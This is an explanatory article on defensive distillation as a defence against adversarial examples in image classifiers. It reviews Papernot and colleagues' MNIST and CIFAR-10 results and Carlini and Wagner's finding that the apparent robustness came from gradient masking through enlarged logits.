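# Defensive distillation against adversarial examples, and how it held up under later attacks

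## Adversarial examples, softmax temperature and measures of robustness

Defensive distillation is a way of training a neural network so that small, malicious changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapting a technique that other researchers had devised for shrinking large networks. Their first tests were very encouraging. A year later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Much of the later argument concerns why the first tests had come out so well.

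The defence applies to classifiers, networks that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. The experiments repeatedly use two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks.

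### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a model misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term after finding such inputs for every network and image they studied. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero but left the digits easy to read. The network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise more than ten times as large, which made them hardly legible to a person, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

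An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output one wrong class chosen in advance, such as 8 for an image of a 3. Targeted success rates depend on how the tester picks the targets, and Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or build a stand-in and attack that. Attacking a stand-in works because of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a small MNIST network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for another, while larger random noise caused no errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*,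 a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming a white-box attacker. This follows a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design.

A white-box attacker's main tool is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, a list with one number per pixel giving how fast the output would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker can compute it with little computation using backpropagation, the same procedure that computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights during training.

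Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why following the gradient is so effective. Their argument starts with a single unit that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can increase the sum most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. For an MNIST image and ε = 0.1, the increase is about 78 times that average, although each pixel contributes only a tenth of the magnitude of its own weight. Random noise does not change the sum on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

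Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and they turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and y is the correct class. The attack takes one step and changes every pixel by the same amount. With ε = 0.25 it produced an error rate of 89.4% on an MNIST network. Training on randomly perturbed images barely helped, with error rates on FGSM examples still at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, takes small steps and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted range.

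Adversarial training is the defence that follows most directly from this. The trainer keeps generating adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

Just before its output, a classifier computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_N for N classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

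F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

T is the temperature, which is ordinarily 1. Suppose a network with three classes computes the logits (6, 0, 0). At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.995, 0.002 and 0.002. At T = 20 the exponents shrink to 0.3, 0 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first class remains the most probable at any temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, and so does the exponential. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/N.

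The softmax probabilities depend only on z/T, the logits divided by the temperature, so logits of (120, 0, 0) at T = 20 give exactly the same output as (6, 0, 0) at T = 1.

### Distillation as compression

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used high temperatures to transfer what a large network, the teacher, had learned to a smaller network, the student, which takes less computation to run. The teacher first trains on the ordinary labels. It then processes a set of inputs at a high temperature, and its output probabilities become the student's training targets, called soft labels. The student trains at the same temperature, which returns to 1 after training.

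Soft labels carry information that a class label lacks. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Another 2 might have these probabilities reversed. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but at T = 1 they are so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training. At T = 20 the same logits give the 3 about half the weight of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third, which is enough for the student to learn from.

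In the limit of high temperature the procedure reduces to something simple. If z_i are the student's logits, v_i the teacher's, and both sets average zero for each input, then the gradient of the training loss with respect to z_i is approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

which means that the student is just learning to match the teacher's logits. The T² in the denominator has a practical side: anyone who mixes soft labels with ordinary ones has to multiply the soft part by T², or its influence fades as the temperature rises.

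On the MNIST test set, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when trained with the teacher's soft labels at T = 20. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like entirely from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

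Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation uses the same architecture for teacher and student because it aims to make the model more robust, not smaller. In 2026 papers, however, "distillation defence" usually means a defence against outsiders training a copy of a model on its outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense.

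### Distances and measures of robustness

Researchers in this area use three distances to measure how small a change to an input is. L0 distance is the number of input values that differ. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared differences. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Changing four pixels of an MNIST image by 0.5 each gives an L0 distance of 4, an L2 distance of 1.0 and an L∞ distance of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 784, 2.8 and 0.1. The first change is smaller by L0 and L2 but larger by L∞. The two changes also look different, since the first adds a few conspicuous dots and the second a faint haze over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly. A defence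 tested under one distance may be useless under another.

Once a distance metric is chosen, the most common measure of robustness is the attack success rate within a budget, which is the share of attempts that produce the wrong class without exceeding a set distance. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, stopped an attempt once it had altered more than 112 input values, which on MNIST is one pixel in seven. A success rate means little without its budget, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the entire image.

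Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has modified them. For untargeted attacks, this figure and the attack success rate can each be calculated from the other, given the model's accuracy on clean inputs. If a model has 99% accuracy on clean images and the attack succeeds on 10% of those it classifies correctly, its accuracy under attack is 89.1%. This conversion does not work for targeted attacks, because an attack can miss its target class and still cause an error, as when the attacker wants a 3 to be classified as an 8 but the model classifies it as a 5.

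The average minimum perturbation does away with the budget. For each input x one takes the smallest change δ that alters the class, and averages over inputs:

ρ(F) = E[Δ(x, F)], where Δ(x, F) = min ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

with F here standing for the class that the model outputs. This is Papernot and colleagues' formal definition of robustness. It suits attacks that keep going until they succeed. As Carlini and colleagues point out, such an attack should reach 100% success eventually, if only by turning the image into a genuine member of another class, so the informative number is how far it had to go. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the budget, which shows at a glance whether a defence fails gradually or all at once.

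The last measure is the size of the gradient. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that where gradients are large, a small change to the input produces a large change in the output, so shrinking them should make attacks harder. Anyone with the model can compute gradient size directly, but it describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. The output can be almost perfectly flat around an image and change abruptly a little further out, in which case the gradient at the image gives an attacker no indication of how to alter it. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where the gradients are useless to the attacker but adversarial examples remain nearby.

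### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The minimum perturbation is a property of the model, but it is very hard to compute. Neural networks are not convex functions, so a search that goes downhill can stop at a local minimum. In practice, testers run an attack and record the distance at which it succeeds. This distance is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, since if the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.1, the nearest one is at 0.1 or closer. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one.

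Two networks tested with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can both show a 1% attack success rate for different reasons. The first may have an adversarial example within 0.05 of every image, but some peculiarity of the network causes the attack to find only one in a hundred. The second may have no adversarial examples within 0.1 for 99% of its images. A better attack would raise the success rate to 100% on the first network and leave it at 1% on the second. A weak attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. For this reason Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

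Researchers have used small networks to measure how loose the bound from a good attack is. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. They narrowed the distance step by step to find the true minimum. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, but the verifier still finished only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches on the ordinarily trained version. In those 38 cases, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.042, and the proven minimum averaged 0.038. The averages were close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found, because its search had stopped at a local minimum. The same method confirmed that adversarial training made this network more robust, raising the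 proven minimum by a factor of about 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can succeed with a smaller change on the inputs examined.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, extended exact verification to networks of more than 100,000 units. For one MNIST classifier and perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the networks they tested, they also found more adversarial examples with their verifier than with a strong gradient-based attack.

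Proof methods that need less computation give lower bounds, distances within which no adversarial example can exist, but these can also be very loose. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the lower bounds for ten MNIST images were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from PGD, for both normally and adversarially trained networks, so the true minimum distance could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

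## The original method and its tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that left a network's architecture almost unchanged, kept its accuracy on clean inputs, did not slow down classification and protected inputs close to the training data. Several existing ideas failed these conditions. They argued that weight decay, which penalises large weights, would make the network underfit, and that penalising large gradients directly would hamper training. Defensive distillation changes only how a network is trained, so it meets the conditions on architecture and speed. The defender trains two networks but deploys only one, so the extra computation happens only during training.

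### The training procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender collects training images with their ordinary labels. Each of these hard labels is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the correct class.
2. A first network, the teacher, trains on these images and labels with its softmax at a high temperature T, for instance 20.
3. The defender runs the same training images through the teacher, still at temperature T, and records the output probabilities as soft labels.
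4. A second network with the same architecture trains on the same images, now with the soft labels as targets, again at temperature T.
5. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys the second network, the distilled network.

No step of defensive distillation uses adversarial examples. Adversarial training requires the defender to choose an attack to train against. Papernot and colleagues instead hoped to make the network smoother around its training images, and so harder for any attack to fool. They gave two arguments for expecting this, one about the soft labels and one about the temperature.

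### The argument from soft labels

With hard labels, the loss for an image X whose correct class is t reduces to

−log F_t(X)

where F_t is the probability that the network gives to class t. The only way to lower this loss is to push F_t towards 1 and all the other probabilities towards 0. Papernot and colleagues considered this a flaw, because it teaches the network to be extremely confident even about images that share features of two classes, such as an 8 with strokes that also occur in a 3. The distilled network F^d has a different loss:

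−Σ_i F_i(X) log F^d_i(X)

Suppose the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The distilled network's loss is about 0.67 if it gives the same two probabilities, and about 1.85 if it gives "7" a probability of 0.99. The soft label thus discourages the distilled network from being more certain than the teacher. Papernot and colleagues expected this training to make the network fit individual images less tightly and give more sensible outputs for inputs near them.

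Papernot et al. acknowledged that the loss is lowest when the distilled network's output equals the teacher's, so perfect training would reproduce the teacher, including its adversarial examples. They argued that real training never reaches this minimum, because the optimisation problem is not convex and the training set is finite, and reported that the distilled network did behave better than the teacher in their experiments. The benefit therefore depends on how training misses the minimum, and they offered no analysis of why it should miss in a way that helps.

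Papernot and colleagues also drew on a theorem from learning theory about learning rules that come close to the lowest possible loss on their training set and are stable, which means that swapping one training example hardly changes the loss on any input. According to the theorem, such a rule generalises, so its expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable. They reasoned that distillation is stable because, at a suitable temperature, two teachers whose training sets differ in one image produce almost the same soft labels. They conceded that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one, and that such results are hard to obtain for neural networks in general.

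Even a complete proof of generalisation would not have settled whether distillation resists adversarial examples. Generalisation concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, and Papernot and colleagues noted that adversarial examples need not come from that source. The stability condition is also easy to satisfy with labels that contain almost no information. If the temperature is so high that every soft label is close to 1/N for each of the N classes, swapping a training image changes almost nothing.

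### The argument from the temperature

The second argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how fast each output probability changes with each input value. For a softmax at temperature T, its entries are

∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i / T) · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues concluded from this formula that, for fixed logits, raising T makes every entry smaller, because T appears in the denominator and also divides the logits before the exponential.

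The conclusion holds for large enough T but not at every temperature. For example, if the logits are (6, 0, 0) and an input value affects the second and third logits equally, the derivative of the first probability with respect to that input is F₁(1 − F₁)/T times the difference between the first logit's derivative and that of either other logit. This factor is about 0.005 at T = 1, 0.012 at T = 20 and 0.0002 at T = 1,000. It rises at first because the first probability is so close to 1 at T = 1 that it barely changes when the logits do.

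A more serious gap is that step 5 sets T back to 1, so the formula for high T no longer describes the deployed network. Papernot and colleagues replied that changing the temperature does not alter the weights or the order of the classes, so the reduced sensitivity should remain "encoded in the weights". They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

The intuition relies on the logits staying the same as T rises, but nothing in training holds them fixed. The output depends only on the logits divided by T, so a network trained at T = 100 can fit its labels by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that this happens, and that the larger logits make the gradients vanish at T = 1 without making the network harder to fool.

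### The attack in the tests

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which most of the same researchers had devised a little earlier. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* as a targeted attack that changes few pixels, each by a large amount. It therefore aims for a small L0 distance.

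The attacker chooses a target class t and computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. Each pair of pixels (p, q) then receives two numbers:

α = Σ_{i ∈ {p,q}} ∂F_t/∂x_i

β = Σ_{i ∈ {p,q}} Σ_{j ≠ t} ∂F_j/∂x_i

The first, α, estimates how much brightening both pixels would raise the target class's score. The second, β, estimates the combined effect on the scores of all the other classes. The attack considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0 and picks the one with the largest −α · β. It sets both pixels to their maximum value of 1, removes them from the list of candidates, recomputes all the derivatives and repeats. On CIFAR-10, where preprocessing had stretched the input values to a range of roughly −2.2 to 2.6, Papernot and colleagues set each chosen value to 2.

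The attack changes pixels in pairs because very few single pixels satisfy both conditions. In an example from the JSMA paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but raises the other classes by 0.1, so it fails the second condition. Another lowers the other classes by 6 but has a target derivative of −0.5, so it fails the first. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair qualifies, with a score of about 26.6.

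The search stops when it has used up its budget of changes or the network outputs the target class. It is greedy, meaning that it always changes the pair of pixels that looks best at the moment and never undoes a change, so it can miss a set of pixels that would have worked.

The budget of 112 changed values came from the original experiments on undefended networks, in which Papernot and colleagues limited the attack to 14.5% of an image's 784 pixels. The attack changed two pixels per round, so the limit allowed 56 rounds, or 112 pixels. Within this limit, the attack succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST images, and raising the limit increased the success rate only slightly. Successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average.

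A study of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported the same limit. Participants named the correct digit for 95.3% of unaltered images and about 90% of images in which at most 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784) had changed. Above that level, their accuracy fell to 71%.

Whether the attack uses derivatives of the logits or of the probabilities matters a good deal for the results on distilled networks. The JSMA paper used the logits, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the scores less reliable. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains the others must lose, and β is just −α. With logits, α and β can vary independently, and the two conditions filter out different pairs. Carlini and Wagner report in a footnote that, according to Papernot and colleagues, the attacks on distilled networks used the softmax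 output, so the defence experiments relied on the derivatives that the JSMA paper had avoided.

### Attack success at different temperatures

Papernot and colleagues used a nine-layer network design for each dataset, with four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, two pooling layers, which shrink the image, two fully connected layers and a softmax. The CIFAR-10 version was larger. For each model, they attacked 100 randomly chosen test images nine times each, once for every wrong class, which gave 900 targeted attempts. They then repeated the test on distilled networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. All the networks ran at a temperature of 1 during the attack.

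| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate dropped from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Most of the drop on MNIST came between T = 2 and T = 10, while the rate on CIFAR-10 fell more gradually.

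The effect is far too large to be chance, but the small differences at the bottom of the MNIST column mean little. A rate of 0.45% corresponds to 4 successes in 900 attempts, and 1.34% to 12. Because the 900 attempts come from only 100 images, a couple of images that were unusually easy to attack could account for the whole difference. The paper's CIFAR-10 figures also disagree slightly, though not enough to change the overall result. It gives both 87.89% and 89.9% for the network without distillation, and both 18.23% and 16.76% for T = 20.

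The network distilled at T = 1 went through the entire procedure, with a teacher and soft labels, but without a raised temperature. JSMA still succeeded against it 91% of the time on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often than against the undistilled network. Training on another network's probabilities is evidently not enough to stop the attack.

Training with soft labels at T = 1 is a weak test of the soft-label argument on MNIST, because an ordinary network is nearly certain about most digits and its probabilities are almost the same as hard labels. CIFAR-10 is a somewhat better test because the network was less certain there. Papernot and colleagues report that its highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, leaving an average of 0.28 for the other classes, yet the attack succeeded in 92.78% of attempts. In one other comparison, they trained a network on hard labels slightly evened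 out by a fixed formula. The attack still had 86% success on MNIST, which they took as support for the value of the teacher's probabilities. However, that network did not train at a high temperature as a distilled one does, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the temperature.

Separating the effect of temperature from that of soft labels would have required testing a network trained on hard labels at T = 100 and run at T = 1. The procedure already produces such a network, because the teacher is trained on hard labels at the same temperature as the distilled network. If JSMA had also failed on the teacher, the temperature alone would have explained the result. Papernot and colleagues report attack results for distilled networks and for networks without distillation, but not for teachers trained at high temperatures.

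Papernot et al. suggested that the defence stops improving at high temperatures because the labels cannot get much softer. The CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the 0.10 that each of ten equally likely classes would receive. However, their explanation depends on the temperature at which this network was trained, which they do not state. A network trained at T = 40 can learn larger logits to compensate, and its highest probability would then be well above 0.11.

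### Accuracy and confidence

The defence had little effect on accuracy. The MNIST network classified 99.51% of the clean test images correctly without distillation and 99.05% with distillation at T = 20. Its loss of accuracy stayed below 1.28 percentage points at all temperatures. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 80.95% to 81.39% at T = 20 and fell by at most 1.37 points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues suggested T = 20 as a compromise for MNIST.

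The 0.46-point drop in MNIST accuracy nearly doubled the number of errors on the 10,000 test images, from 49 to 95. This would still have been a small loss for a defence that seemed to stop nearly every attack. Adversarially trained networks commonly lose some accuracy on clean images too.

Papernot and colleagues also measured how confident the CIFAR-10 networks were. They averaged the probability of the predicted class over the test images, counting each misclassified image as zero. This average rose from 71.85% for a network distilled at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the T = 20 network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, it must have given its correct answers an average probability of about 99.6%.

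Papernot and colleagues presented the increase in confidence as a further benefit of distillation, but this is hard to reconcile with their first argument, that hard labels make networks overconfident. The distilled network was more confident than before, with almost no probability left for a second class. The enlarged logits easily explain this, because a network whose logits are scaled for T = 20 gives very extreme probabilities when it runs at T = 1.

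### The size of the gradients

Papernot and colleagues tested whether distillation made the network less sensitive by computing the average size of the gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, 4,763 images had an average above 0.001. With distillation at T = 100, only 172 did, and the number of images with an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. They summarised this as a reduction in gradient size by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

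The factor describes a typical image and cannot apply to the average across all images. The 172 images that stayed above 0.001 keep that average above 0.000017, whatever happened to the rest. Distillation at T = 100 therefore made the gradients practically disappear for about four images in five and left ordinary gradients for a small minority. The published results do not show whether the 5.11% of attempts that still succeeded were on images in this minority.

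Gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ are also hard to compute with accurately. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit floating point, which begins to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. JSMA ranks pairs of pixels by the product of two sums of gradients, which is smaller still. If it used the softmax output, as Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner, then for most images it had to pick pixels using numbers that the computer could barely distinguish from zero. It would then fail even if there were an adversarial example nearby.

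Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother around its inputs, so that an attacker would have to make larger changes to them. However, gradient masking would also produce small gradients, and very large logits are enough to cause this masking.

### The average minimum perturbation

The last experiment was meant to measure robustness as the average minimum perturbation. For each of the 10,000 test images, Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA towards all nine wrong classes and kept the attempt that changed the fewest input values. On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) without distillation to 13.79% (about 108) with distillation at T = 20, which they reported as an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%. Elsewhere the paper gives the MNIST figure with distillation as 14.08%.

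The 13.79% average is close to the attack's budget of 112 out of 784 pixels, or 14.29%. It is therefore important to know how the average treats images on which all nine attempts failed, but the paper does not explain this. In the earlier JSMA experiments, the same group published one average for successful attempts only and another that included failures, for which the attack had used its full budget.

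The success rates give a good idea of how common such images were. At T = 20 the attack succeeded in about 12 of 900 attempts on MNIST. Even if each success was on a different image, at least 88 of the 100 images resisted all nine attempts. Assuming that the full test set was similar, there are three ways in which the average could have come out at 13.79%:

- Papernot and colleagues counted failures as 14.29%. The 88 images then contribute almost the entire average, and the other 12 need only have required about 80 pixels each to bring it to 13.79%.
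- They left the failures out. The average then describes at most about an eighth of the images, those on which the attack worked.
- They let the attack run past 112 pixels for this experiment. The 88 images would all have needed more than 14.29%, and to produce an average as low as 13.79% nearly all of them would have had to give way just beyond the old limit.

The third explanation would be an odd coincidence, while the first fits both the numbers and the group's earlier practice. If the first is right, the 790% increase is mostly the success rate in another form. If the budget had been 200 pixels and the attack had still failed, the average would have been near 25% and the reported increase about twice as large for the same network.

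The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. Each image has 3,072 input values, three for each of its 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 112 is only 3.6% of them. The average of 2.56% is well below that, and at T = 50 enough attempts succeeded for more than half of the images to have had at least one success. The increase may therefore reflect more attempts that worked but needed more changes. Even so, it is an increase in the number of changes JSMA needed, which is only an upper bound on the minimum needed.

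Papernot and colleagues also remarked that people begin to misread digits at about the level of change needed to fool the distilled MNIST network, so an attacker could no longer hide the manipulation. But JSMA's budget was already at the level where people's accuracy dropped in the Mechanical Turk study, so any defence that made the attack run out of budget on most images would have produced an average close to that level.

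### What the authors expected of other attacks

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one attack. They wrote that the defence could still be vulnerable to FGSM, genetic algorithms and attacks based on L-BFGS, the optimisation method Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples. They had measured distance only by the number of changed values, and they called for tests with other measures. The method also requires a model with a softmax or similar output to which a temperature can be applied.

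They were nevertheless optimistic, citing preliminary results that other researchers had obtained against FGSM with smoothed labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, soon reported that distillation also reduced the success of FGSM. This was only a partly independent test, because FGSM, like the first step of JSMA, takes its direction from the gradient at the original image. If distillation had merely made the gradients useless, both attacks would have failed for the same reason.

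They were more confident about how the defence would fare against an attacker who knew about it. They argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already designed to be approximately optimal whatever the model. Even if an attacker knew about the distillation, they wrote, "it is not clear how he could exploit this". JSMA is a weak basis for this claim. It is a greedy search that cannot undo a bad choice, and its designers had already found that it worked better on logits than on probabilities. An attacker who knew that the network had been trained at a high temperature could have taken the obvious step of going back to the logits or dividing them by T before computing the gradients.

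The paper also mentions an attacker who trains a separate network, makes adversarial examples for it and relies on transferability. Papernot and colleagues used this possibility to justify giving the attacker full access to the model, but they made all their adversarial examples directly on the network under test. Examples made for an undistilled network would not have depended on the distilled network's gradients, so trying them would have been a simple way to check whether those gradients made the attack fail.

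*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still repeats the early figures, saying that distillation cuts attack success from 95% to under 0.5%, shrinks gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and raises the average minimum number of changed features by about 800%. The survey does not report that later attacks defeated distillation, though it cites the paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke it. It lists the attack from that paper among the tests of several other defences, but lists only FGSM and JSMA for distillation. A figure caption describes distillation as effective against white-box attacks, although Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacks on it succeeded every time.

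The survey's comparison table gives the best performance of defensive distillation as "95.8% (MNIST)", but no result for a distilled network in the original paper matches this number. The closest figure in that paper is 95.89%, the success rate of the attack on the undefended network.

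## The attack that rescaled the network's outputs

In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner published a short note explaining why JSMA had failed on distilled networks and showing that a few small changes made it work again. They trained their own copies of the nine-layer MNIST network and distilled at T = 100, the temperature at which the defence had looked strongest. Their copies classified 99.4% of clean images correctly without distillation and 99.1% with it.

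The L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, about 83 times as much. The norm varied widely on both networks, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457, respectively.

Training at T = 100 explains growth of roughly this size. If an ordinary network has a gap of 6 between its two highest logits for an image, the distilled network needs a gap of 600 to produce the same probabilities at that temperature. The logits stay that large when the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

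### Why the gradients vanish

At a temperature of 1, the softmax is F_i = exp(z_i) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Differentiating this quotient with respect to the class's own logit z_i, and then with respect to the logit z_k of another class, gives

∂F_i/∂z_i = F_i (1 − F_i)

∂F_i/∂z_k = −F_i F_k

Since 1 − F_i is the sum of the other classes' probabilities, both derivatives are made up of products of two different classes' probabilities. When the softmax is saturated, meaning that one class has a probability close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, every such product is tiny, so changing the logits hardly changes the outputs.

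For two classes whose logits differ by 6, the product is about exp(−6), or 0.0025, which is large enough for an attack to use. For a gap of 600, it is about exp(−600), or 10⁻²⁶¹. The distilled network's logits also change 100 times as fast when a pixel changes, but multiplying so small a number by 100 makes no practical difference. 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−600) to zero, as it does for any gap above about 104. 64-bit arithmetic can represent 10⁻²⁶¹, but JSMA multiplies two sums of about this size, and the result would be zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

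An attacker who has the network can undo this by dividing its logits by 100 before applying the softmax. The gap returns to 6 and the product to 0.0025. If the distilled network's logits are exactly 100 times those of the ordinary network, the two networks then have the same gradients.

### Identical classifications, different gradients

Rescaling a network's logits doesn't change its classifications. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer of an ordinary network A by 100 gives a network B that has the same architecture and puts every possible image in the same class as A does. The two networks therefore have the same adversarial examples, and the smallest perturbation that changes an image's class is the same for both. Yet where A has a logit gap of 6, B's gradients are smaller than A's by about 256 orders of magnitude. The same construction, with an arbitrary factor, appears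 in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022).

Gradient size therefore cannot measure robustness unless the scale of the logits is fixed. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. For an image whose top two logits differ by 6, multiplying the logits by 13 is enough to shrink the gradient that much.

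By the same reasoning, Papernot and colleagues' argument from the temperature fails because it assumed fixed logits. If training makes the logits T times larger, dividing them by T gives back the ordinary logits, and the factor 1/T in front of the Jacobian formula cancels against derivatives that are T times larger. At its training temperature, such a network is therefore exactly as sensitive as an ordinary network at T = 1. Its gradients become small only when the defender resets the temperature to 1, because the weights still encode the larger scale of the logits. Papernot and colleagues had expected this step to leave the sensitivity unaffected.

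A real distilled network is not an exact multiple of an ordinary one, since it is trained separately and on different labels, so it could still be somewhat more robust. But small gradients at T = 1 are not evidence that it is.

This is a very simple form of gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, notes that a defender can mask gradients without intending to or knowing it, which fits Papernot and colleagues, who had set out to make the network smoother. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric to compare its extent across networks. Rescaled logits show how masking can vary in degree. As the factor rises from 1 to 100, the gradients shrink gradually until the computer rounds them to zero, while the adversarial examples remain the same.

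### Why both versions of JSMA fail

Papernot and colleagues used the version of JSMA that differentiates the softmax outputs. That version considers only pairs of pixels with α > 0, where α is the estimated gain for the target class, so it cannot select any pair once every derivative has rounded to zero.

The version of JSMA that differentiates the logits always has usable derivatives, because logits do not saturate. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version fails because it gives every class the same importance. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the target 0 and a third class −100. Brightening a certain pair of pixels would lower the correct class by 5, raise the target by 5 and raise the third class by 10. The target and the correct class would then be tied at 5, and the third class, now at −90, would still have a probability of practically zero. But JSMA requires β, the combined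 effect on all classes other than the target, to be negative. Here β is −5 + 10 = 5, so JSMA rejects the pair.

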